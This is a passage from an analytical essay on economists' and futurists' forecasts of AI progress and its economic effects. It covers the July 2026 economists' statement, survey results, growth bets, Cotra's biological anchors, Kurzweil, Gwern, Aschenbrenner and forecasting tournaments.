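Acemoglu's interviews in July got less attention than his signature on a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published on 13 July. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford organised the statement with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, from Paul Krugman on the left to the historian Niall Ferguson on the right.

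The statement has only three paragraphs. By signing it, a person agrees to the following:

- AI "may" become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
- This "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It could bring large-scale job losses and also much higher living standards.
- People who study the economy, make policy or lead technology companies "must act now". They should work out what such AI would do to the economy, and create rules, incentives and institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

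The first two points contain no probabilities, so people who give the transformation a 3% chance and people who give it a 90% chance can both sign. Signatories do not forecast growth or unemployment, or endorse any particular law, tax or programme. Only the third point is firm, and it is about what people should do.

It was also the point Acemoglu cared about. Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, in which Smith explains why he didn't sign, quotes Acemoglu's account. Acemoglu had felt unable to sign the original version and helped revise it. He wholeheartedly agreed with the ending about steering AI, which he had advocated for more than a decade. He would probably have signed the same text in 2024, so his signature is almost no evidence that he changed his mind about growth.

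Others' decisions about whether to sign are just as hard to interpret. Cowen signed a text about a change larger than the Industrial Revolution, and two days later told Acemoglu that he completely rejected "the crazy utopian or dystopian estimates". Mordecai Kurz of Stanford signed although he thought the statement too weak. Andrew McAfee, who has written several books with Brynjolfsson, thought "may" was too cautious a word for the progress of AI. But he did not sign, and explained in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* that the rest of the text left him disappointed and frustrated.

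Most of the criticism concerned the third point. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution was glad that no policymaker had decided to steer the steam engine, and thought those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Smith argued that inventors can't tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them, and cited Hinton's forecast about radiologists. He also feared that signatories would lend their names to whatever policies the organisers proposed later. Someone could hold these objections to the policy whether they expected AI's effects to be tiny or enormous.

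The statement is better evidence about the profession's mood. By then, some economists had described changing their minds and said when they did. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago told the New York Times in the spring that he had been on the sceptical side when ChatGPT appeared. He changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a reasoning model, and began to think of AI as potentially "an industrial revolution-scale event, if not more". His account of his earlier view is from memory, but he attributed the change to a new capability.

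### What 69 economists expected

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran it with several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. The survey was meant to show what the economics profession thinks, which quotations from economists who happen to talk to reporters cannot do.

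Participants divided their probability among three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can run laboratories with some supervision and finish programming tasks that take a person five days, and robots can do basic chores. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and factory work better than people. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% probability and the rapid one 14%.

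| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Economists | 61% |
| AI experts | 62% |
| Accurate forecasters | 55% |
| Public | 59% |

The economists and the AI experts expected about the same of the technology, so lower expectations cannot explain why the economists forecast small effects. They expected the American economy to grow about 2.5% a year in the long run. Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5%, about the same as in the 1990s. That extra percentage point would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than it would otherwise be.

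They gave several reasons. A shortage of human labour in some industries would limit the gains from others. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took decades to raise productivity. Power stations and data centres take years to build, while an ageing population and trade wars would slow growth anyway. Several pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%. This is a base-rate argument like Caplan's, except that economists have actually counted the cases. It is weakened by the fact that none of those cases included machines that can run a company.

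It is hard to believe that growth would only match its pace under Bill Clinton if robots could do nearly all factory work and AI could manage firms. Some economists evidently doubted it too. In the rapid scenario, their 80% range for annual growth in 2050 ran from a disappointing 1% to 7%, which is twice their median forecast.

Their forecasts for work were more worrying than those for growth. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work. Economists expected this share to fall to 58% by 2050 without assuming rapid AI progress, while the Congressional Budget Office projects 62.2%. With rapid progress, they expected it to fall to 55%, and attributed about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by then, a level last seen in 1939.

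The widest disagreements were about policy. Among the public, 57% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists, and 48% supported a universal basic income, compared with 37% of economists. Economists preferred paying for retraining, which 72% supported, though they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law. The groups' forecasts of AI progress had differed by at most seven percentage points.

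The survey closed in February 2026, before the AI mathematics of that summer and autumn, so respondents might answer the capability questions differently now. Economists still disagreed about jobs in June. In a Wall Street Journal survey of sixteen economists, including Acemoglu and his MIT colleague David Autor, eight expected AI to make no net difference to the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) and MIT Stone Center's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026).

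### Autor, Brynjolfsson and Cowen

In 2014 David Autor explained the limits of automation with a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, that we know more than we can tell. Programmers could automate bookkeeping because they could write down its rules, but they couldn't do that for making a persuasive argument or recognising a chair. Autor therefore expected people to keep such work for a long time. He knew machine learning might get round the problem by learning from examples, but its results didn't impress him much.

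After language models appeared, Autor gave up his earlier view of what machines could learn but still held that new technology creates new work. That second view rests on separate evidence, including research he took part in showing that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. In February 2024 he argued in the magazine Noema that AI's ability to learn unwritten skills could help more people do expert work, as nurses with extra training already do some of what only doctors used to do. In 2026 Tawil classed him as a "conditional optimist", someone who thinks AI could create a great many jobs but doesn't take it for granted.

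Brynjolfsson was optimistic about AI long before ChatGPT. In 2017 he and two colleagues argued that AI was already impressive but that its benefits would be slow to appear in the statistics, because companies first have to reorganise. Statisticians don't count the money and effort spent on this as output, so the figures understate productivity at first and overstate it later.

Brynjolfsson backed this view with a bet against Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, who thinks that the great inventions of the century after 1870 raised living standards in ways nobody can repeat. Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity outside farming grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029. Government figures from early 2025 put the average since late 2019 at about 1.8%. Most of that growth came before many companies used language models, so either man could win for reasons that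 have little to do with AI.

Brynjolfsson now expects AI's effects to come sooner and worries more about jobs. In April 2026 he said that new technology sometimes takes decades to raise productivity, but "I don't think it's going to be decades this time." Acemoglu now calls him the main scholar showing the potential job losses. Brynjolfsson's call to build AI that complements people predates ChatGPT and was the theme of an essay he published in 2022.

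Cowen became known in 2011 for *The Great Stagnation*, in which he argued that rich countries had used up the easy sources of growth. By April 2025 he was willing to call OpenAI's o3 AGI, a claim many AI researchers still disputed, but this made little difference to his growth forecast. In January 2025 he had guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to growth, and he gave Acemoglu a similar figure in July 2026. He recalled that the computers of the late 1990s had added at least that much, and said he would be shocked if AI added less.

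Doubling all three inputs to Acemoglu's formula gives half a percentage point a year, which is Cowen's forecast and about eight times Acemoglu's own. Yet both men see themselves as rejecting the industry's extravagant claims. When Cowen pressed him, Acemoglu answered that companies had invested in computers for twenty years before the boom of the late 1990s, and that productivity growth over the whole period was unremarkable. He expected the same from AI, with "one or two years of very rapid growth" in the decade. If one or two years in ten gained an extra half point, the average gain would be 0.05 to 0.1 points a year, close to his original forecast, so a single good year would not show which of them was right.

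### What the statistics can show

Acemoglu wrote in July 2026 that AI had not yet appeared in the productivity statistics, and compared this to the situation in 1987, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in those statistics. Tawil reports that Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, think AI has begun to raise measured productivity, and that others dispute this.

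The figures can hardly settle such a dispute quickly. American productivity fell in 2022 and grew by more than 2% in 2024, and AI was not the main reason for either. Suppose yearly growth typically strays 1.5 points from its average, and that economists somehow knew what it would have been without AI. To detect an effect of size d with reasonable confidence, they would need about

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 1.5}{d}\right)^2$$

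years of data. For Cowen's half point, this gives 36 years. For Acemoglu's 0.07 points, it gives about 1,800. No national statistic will ever confirm his forecast, and a decade of ordinary growth would be nearly as consistent with Cowen's. A sustained rise of two points or so would refute both within about a decade.

In early 2026 nearly one American company in five told the Census Bureau that it had used AI in the previous two weeks, and in some industries the rate was twice as high. Adoption has been fast by historical standards, but the survey counts a company that uses AI to write a few emails the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. Acemoglu said in August that he saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond programming, and that employment in customer service had barely changed.

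The most discussed evidence of job losses comes from Brynjolfsson and his colleagues at Stanford, who used payroll records from the company ADP. A November 2025 version of their paper found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other workers. In July, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that a dashboard the group built later, covering 4.6 million workers, showed the number of young workers in those occupations shrinking by more than 4% a year.

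Smith pointed out that same month that the share of Americans aged 20 to 24 with a job was about what it had been before ChatGPT, and so was the share of young graduates. Both this and the Stanford result may be right. If the affected group holds 1% of all jobs, a 16% fall removes only 0.16% of all jobs, and some of the young people who would have taken them will have found others. But the Stanford result also has other possible explanations, such as high interest rates and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. It also depends on which jobs count as exposed. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they disagreed most about the jobs people worry about most, including telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

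By mid-2026, employment figures did not support predictions of mass unemployment within a few years. They also did not favour Acemoglu's view over Brynjolfsson's, because both had expected total employment to look stable at this stage.

### Fifteen percent in a year

Forecasts of explosive growth are much easier to test than these, because nobody could overlook such growth. On 14 August 2026 Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, proposed a bet on X. Over the next two days the parties agreed on the terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (MacAskill, Albanie and colleagues, 2026). William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each against $200,000 from Andrew Ho.

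MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, rises by 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. The parties measure the rise from the highest earlier level, so a recovery from a crash doesn't count. Without this rule, the rebound from the pandemic would have come close to settling such a bet, because output in the spring of 2021 was about 12% higher than a year earlier, though hardly above its pre-pandemic level. Only humans count as persons, even if official statisticians one day include AI systems in the population.

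At odds of 4 to 1, MacAskill's side needs a better than 20% chance of winning, and Moll's side better than 80%. Moll can therefore believe there is a one-in-ten chance of the fastest American growth since the Second World War and still think he has a good bet. MacAskill may think the chance is well above 20%, because money is worth less to a winner in a world that has become so rich. His winnings would not go to him, since Moll would send the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Barnett paid in advance in his bet with Caplan, but nobody has done so here, so the winners must trust the losers to pay. If Moll and Ho lost, they would have to pay during an enormous economic upheaval.

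Fifteen percent is more than twice the top of the range the surveyed economists gave for growth in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. If no quarter qualifies, Moll and Ho will win the bet in early 2034, about when Acemoglu's ten-year forecast ends. Their win would not show that Acemoglu was right, because they would also win if growth were 8% a year.

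## Writers who expected rapid progress

MacAskill wins that bet only if AI changes the economy faster than any earlier technology did. A few writers had been forecasting such a change for decades. Language models surprised these writers much less than they surprised Hofstadter or Caplan, and Matthews now trusts such forecasters far more than he used to. But a writer can get a date right for bad reasons, so the reasoning needs as much checking as the forecasts.

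### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil has argued since 1990 that technology improves exponentially, and that the rate of improvement rises because each technology helps people make the next one. He claims that 86% of his predictions have come true, a figure the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated. It counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and includes another 12 that were off by a year or two. In 2022 Luu graded the list of predictions that Diamandis's article cited and judged 7% of them correct.

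Kurzweil's forecast about life expectancy shows how he went wrong. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually, so people would gain expected years of life faster than they aged. Luu found that the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States, 0.3 worldwide and 0.1 in the longest-lived groups. Much of the worldwide rise came from preventing early deaths, a gain that can be made only once. A plot of the figures since 1950 would have shown a roughly straight line that was starting to flatten. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the forecast date to 2029.

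Kurzweil made a similar mistake about computer chips. He added one point from before the silicon era to the silicon data, fitted a curve that bent upwards, and took this as evidence of acceleration. Chip engineers at the time expected the opposite, and university courses taught that shrinking transistors would soon bring smaller gains in processor speed. Luu criticizes Kurzweil for looking at the shape of a curve and ignoring what was producing it.

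Kurzweil's date for AI has held up much better. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how he and others estimated the number of operations per second a brain performs and when computers would match it. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, each predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. But the roboticist Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict 2010, and in 1999 he changed his prediction to 2040. The method also counted only the computation needed to run a brain and left out training, which is why language models needed so much computing power. Even if human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil's argument will have missed this.

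The percentage of predictions someone gets right is a poor measure of foresight. Luu gave Caplan 100% because Caplan mostly took the other side of rash bets, but the same caution led Caplan to be wrong about exam grades. Holden Karnofsky, who later bet against Caplan on economic growth, judged past futurists more kindly on his blog, Cold Takes. He thought writers such as Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were fallible but not guessing blindly, and he admitted that nobody has a clear standard for how accurate a futurist should be.

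### What Gwern inferred from GPT-3

Gwern Branwen, the writer who drew attention to Hofstadter's change of mind, published an essay called "The Scaling Hypothesis" in May 2020, just after OpenAI described GPT-3. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2, and the gains from the added size showed no sign of levelling off. Gwern argued that a general-purpose network, trained on enough data with enough computation, would keep developing more sophisticated abilities. He reasoned, much as Chalmers later did against the parrot argument, that once simple tricks stop improving a network's predictions of text, it can improve further only by learning about what the text describes.

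He used the curve that OpenAI had fitted to its models:

$$L(C) = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

where C is the amount of computation used in training and L is the loss. A thousand times more computation than GPT-3 used would therefore cut the loss by another 28%. OpenAI had probably spent only a few million dollars on computing for GPT-3, and governments spend billions on single physics experiments, so Gwern saw no financial reason for scaling to stop there.

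The loss kept falling predictably, as Gwern had expected. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation. Gwern also expected larger models to gain abilities they had not been specifically taught, and GPT-4's exam results support this. He did not say which abilities would appear at which loss.

Gwern's strongest claim, that scaling a simple recipe would lead all the way to human-level intelligence, has never been cleanly tested, because companies changed the recipe. The models that prove theorems in 2026 were also trained by reinforcement learning on enormous numbers of attempts. Gwern's supporters can say that this was scaling too, while Marcus can say that a language model alone was not enough. The essay did not specify what result would settle the disagreement.

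### How much computation is a brain worth?

Gwern gave a reason to expect progress but no date. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a system that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She announced her report in September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that its estimates were "very much in flux".

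According to Epoch AI, she first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made several guesses about how much computation it had taken to "train" one. She called these guesses biological anchors and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | Median number of operations | Weight |
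|---|---|---|
| Everything one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from short tasks | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from long tasks | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Everything all nervous systems computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
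| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

Training GPT-3 had taken roughly 10²³ operations. Task length matters because a network learns only from feedback on whether a change has helped. If that feedback takes a few seconds of reading, the network can learn from many examples with little computation, but if it takes months of work on a project, each example requires far more. Cotra's short tasks last up to about 17 minutes, her medium ones up to 12 days and her long ones up to 32 years. She considered task length her greatest uncertainty.

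She then projected when somebody could afford the computation. She assumed that after 2025 spending on the largest training runs would double every two years, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Taking two and a half years for the algorithms, the three trends multiply to

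$$2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2.5} \approx 2.5$$

so the computation available, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about 2.5 times a year. Cotra's full calculation gave transformative AI an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated the likelihood ratio that this change implied:

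$$\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.15/0.85} \approx 3$$

Her main reason was that an AI able to do most AI research would soon speed up everything else, and it could learn much of that work from short tasks. She had also underestimated nearly tenfold how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, but with growth of 2.5 times a year, that mistake accounted for less than three years of the change in her forecast. Most of the change came from further thought rather than new events. She suspected she was still revising her forecast too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable.

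### Which number was wrong?

By early 2026 many people who follow AI expected human-level systems around 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander asked what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast. He thought Cotra had got the difficult things right, namely that computation would drive progress, that companies would build giant data centres, and that better algorithms would act like extra computation. But a 2025 review by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, found that algorithms had been improving about threefold a year, while Cotra had expected about 1.3 times.

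Cotra had written that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. Because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test, she expected slower progress on transformative AI and lengthened the halving time. Later research found instead that progress looks slow on an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and much faster at the frontier.

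To estimate roughly how much this mattered, suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times GPT-3's computation, which is near the middle of Cotra's anchors, and growth is steady from 2020.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 2.5 times | 2051 |
| Algorithms halve the computation every 16 months, as in her source | 3.1 times | 2044 |
| Measured progress in algorithms (3.0 times) | 5.6 times | 2036 |
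| Measured growth in physical computation (3.6 times) | 4.7 times | 2038 |
| Both measured figures | 10.7 times | 2032 |

This ignores the faster growth in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, so it exaggerates her error about physical computation. Even so, the calculation suggests that Alexander put too much of the blame on algorithms. Companies also spent more than she had assumed and ran their training for longer, and these smaller errors all pushed the date the same way. (Alexander writes that Cotra expected growth of 3.6 times a year, but this seems to be a slip, since her own figures give about 2.5 and 3.6 is the measured growth in physical computation.)

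The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed out the weakness years earlier, writing that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers and that the number for algorithms came from a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected that Cotra had entered her growth rates as fixed numbers. If she had entered ranges, the forecast would have been more uncertain, with a greater chance of early dates.

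A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested another explanation. Cotra may have sensed that a date in the 2050s would sound reasonable, and she might have adjusted something else to compensate if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander answered that she had used the only suitable study available. But her 2022 revision shortened the forecast by changing several other assumptions, so she could have reached an earlier date. Nobody can test the suspicion directly, and it would apply equally to people who shortened their forecasts as short forecasts became fashionable.

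The dispute over the anchors is harder to settle. Alexander noted that dropping all but the middle ones hardly changes the result, because the highest and lowest cancel out. One critic replied that anybody who includes the nervous systems of ancient worms in a forecast about computers has a faulty method of estimating, and that cancelling out two bad estimates doesn't make the remaining ones good. Alexander himself had not put much weight on the report. In his 2022 Astral Codex Ten review, *Biological Anchors*, he jokingly honoured it for having changed his mind by more than zero.

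Cotra's date has also not been proven wrong yet. She defined transformative AI partly by its effect on the economy, which would have to grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Nothing like that has happened, and at least one of her defenders still expects it around 2045. Measurements show that the growth rates she used were wrong, but the claim that her date is twenty years too late is based on other people's forecasts.

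### Yudkowsky's other route

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings Aaronson had found premature in 2009, criticized Cotra's method in December 2021. He argued that writers had been deriving dates for AI from the brain since Moravec, and that this approach had never worked because engineers do not build things the way evolution does. He expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, and he thought 2050 was too late a forecast.

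His argument has a simple form. Transformative AI could come from scaling up the methods of 2020 or from a method nobody had yet invented, so a forecast that counts only the first route gives too low a chance. If scaling has a 47% chance of succeeding by 2050, as Cotra calculated, and a new method has an independent chance of 30%, then

$$1 - (1-0.47)(1-0.30) \approx 63\%$$

Cotra had accepted this point, warning that her model was probably too pessimistic about later dates because researchers would have found other routes by then.

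Alexander credits Yudkowsky with the right conclusion but notes that the method that worked was scaling, from which Yudkowsky had expected less. Others count the reasoning models that began with o1 as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander thinks they changed too little to qualify, since a saving equivalent to a couple of years is small on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

In 2008, Yudkowsky criticised people who hoped to get intelligence out of neural networks they did not understand. He expected a small group with deep insights to build a program that would then improve its own code. In March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4 came out, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the model was smarter than he had thought this technology could become, and the surprise made him more worried. He said he had evidently been wrong about what happens when engineers keep adding layers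 to transformers, and so did not know what the next model would do.

His 2023 admission did not change his main conclusion, unlike an earlier one. In 2008 he described how, as a young man, he had tried to hasten the arrival of superintelligence because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. When he decided that this was false, he began working on making machines safe. The 2023 admission concerned only how engineers would build such machines, and his argument that they would be dangerous did not depend on that. His forecasts of how quickly it would happen did depend on it, because people would have less warning from a program that rewrites itself overnight than from a decade of increasingly expensive models.

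Eliezer Yudkowsky has made few dated forecasts that can be scored. In one, from a discussion in late 2021, he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano gave it 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by about two to one, though both men had thought it unlikely.

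In late 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of basing its grants on a 30-year AI forecast and a low estimate of the danger. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he compared Cotra's kind of caution to that of a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who grants a 10% chance that it will go down as early as next week. A researcher whose centre had received Open Philanthropy money replied that "about 30 years" was a fair summary of the organisation's view in 2020. But he thought the forecast had made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders who take short timelines at all seriously focus on those scenarios, where money can do the most good.

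### Aschenbrenner's powers of ten

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, which gave much nearer dates. He estimated that growth in computation and improvements in algorithms each contributed a gain of about 3.2 times a year, or tenfold combined. Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025 give a combined gain of 10.7 times a year, so his estimate was about right, though he could take much of it from published data that did not exist when Cotra wrote. He also expected gains from removing what he called hobbles, such as a chatbot's inability to think at length before answering. Three months later, OpenAI announced o1, a model designed to think at length before answering.

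Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI investment was too low, though many readers in 2024 had thought his figures absurdly high. Matthews reports that Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, and that companies were on track to spend $650–700 billion, 25–35% more. But spending reflects what investors believe about AI, and they could be wrong. Aschenbrenner also founded an investment fund based on his forecasts, so he gains if others come to share them.

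His forecasts of capability are harder to judge. He expected models to outperform many university graduates by 2025 or 2026. Models did so on the professional tasks in which experts compared GPT-5.4 with experienced workers, although grades in law exams remained uneven. He also called it strikingly plausible that a model could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that date has not passed.

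Extending a measured trend gives some idea of his chances. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a person. In February 2026, Alexander put this at about six hours, doubling roughly every five months. At that pace it reaches 24 hours in December 2026, and by the end of 2027

$$6 \times 2^{22/5} \approx 127 \text{ hours}$$

or about three working weeks. Alexander cites a guess that AI would start to speed up its own development seriously once it could handle tasks of between a few weeks and a few months. The trend would therefore only just reach the bottom of that range by Aschenbrenner's date. If the doubling took seven months, it would give about 53 hours, little more than a week.

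### Counting the misses

These writers look perceptive partly because people remember them for the extrapolations that worked. Luu's two reviews contain many that did not.

| Forecaster | Trend extended | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Ehrlich, 1960s | Population outgrowing food | India could not feed 200 million more people by 1980 | Harvests rose sharply and India fed them |
| Gerard O'Neill, 1981 | Progress in spaceflight | Many space colonies by about 2010 | None |
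| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computing power | Human-level AI in 2010 | Did not happen |
| Patrick Dixon, 1998 | Falling price of telephone lines | Homes with a great many lines by 2005 | Did not happen |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2001 | Life expectancy | Rising by over a year every year by 2011 | Rose far more slowly |

Moravec's case comes from the AI Futures history and the others from Luu. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970), did even worse than chance. He predicted that growth in population, economic output and travel speeds would transform society, just before several of these trends slowed.

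Even pure guessing would have produced somebody who looks prophetic. Suppose twenty writers each pick a year for human-level AI at random from the same century. Each has a one-in-ten chance of landing within five years of the true date, and the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

Correctly predicting one date is therefore weak evidence of a good method. The steps along the way are harder to predict correctly by luck. Gwern expected loss to keep falling, and Aschenbrenner expected a tenfold gain each year. Others could measure both quantities within a few years, and both predictions held. Kurzweil was wrong about most of the steps that Luu checked.

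Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued over how far to trust such trends. Alexander pointed to Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), economic growth and the spread of solar panels as trends that had lasted. He suggested that if AI progress were equally likely to fall behind its trend, match it or exceed it, human-level AI would have about a two-in-three chance of arriving within five to ten years. But the equal chances are an assumption, and his examples are trends that people remember because they lasted. His opponents' lists of past booms and crashes were no better as evidence, because they do not show when this boom will end.

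Luu's own evidence has a similar flaw, as he admits. He started with Wikipedia's list of futurists, but none of them did well, so he had to find good forecasters from memory. The ones he remembered, such as the programmer Steve Yegge and the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their subjects in detail. He might have forgotten equally knowledgeable people who were wrong.

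## Forecasters and AI researchers measured as groups

Luu's doubt about his own memory applies to anyone who identifies good forecasters in hindsight. Several projects have instead recorded whole groups' AI forecasts in advance, and one closed about a month before ChatGPT appeared.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, brought together 169 people between June and October 2022 for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, who had scored unusually well in earlier contests, mostly on questions about world politics.

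The tournament's participants answered 172 questions, some of them about dangers to humanity as late as 2100. Forecasts that distant could not be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so accuracy could not be the only thing rewarded. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes four stages designed to encourage both accurate predictions and persuasive written reasons. The organisers wanted to know whether people who forecast the next few years well have different views about the distant future, and whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. In four months of argument, neither group changed the other's views much.

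By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved on four tests.

| Test | What it measures | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from high school mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from history to law | 25% | 7.2% |
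| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about passages thousands of words long | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Six problems that require written proofs, with gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups gave each of these results less than a 50% chance. A good forecaster can call something 20% likely and see it happen, but four such results are harder to excuse. If the four were independent, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all of them would happen, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000, a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts.

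That overstates the evidence for the experts, because rapid progress in AI raises all four scores together. If the four results reflected a single event, the ratio would be nearer 3. Someone who had no idea in 2022 which group to trust about AI should therefore now put the probability that it is the experts between 74% and 98%.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the specialists expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.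 The AI experts' better scores may be due as much to this optimism as to their knowledge.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group in the tournament beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked about third from the bottom among a hundred participants.

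Individual participants still forecast no more accurately than two rules that need no expertise, "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue". Tetlock had found much the same about political experts. But many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors these rules. "Nothing will change" would have been a very inaccurate forecast for the AI tests.

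The median of everybody's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, though it did not beat the trend rule either. Combining forecasts works when people's errors differ. Suppose each person's error consists of a part b that everybody shares and a private part with standard deviation σ. The typical error of the average of n people is then

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

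If the forecasters' shared error (b) and the spread of their individual errors (σ) are both ten years, one person is typically wrong by about 14 years and the average of 100 people by about 10. Averaging more forecasts doesn't reduce the shared error, which was large for AI.

The institute found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, with all correlations close to zero. This finding is relevant to Matthews's decision to trust people's warnings about AI partly because they had predicted its progress well. The test is weak, however, because few of the 38 questions were about AI and none extended more than about three years ahead. The next set of questions resolves in 2030 and includes one on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

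### From 2060 to 2047

The longest record of what AI researchers expect comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption and to ignore whether anybody would use the machines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the first three surveys.

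| Survey | Researchers who took part | Year with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

(When AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first gave the middle date, it was 2059. Small corrections to the code and data moved it by a year.)

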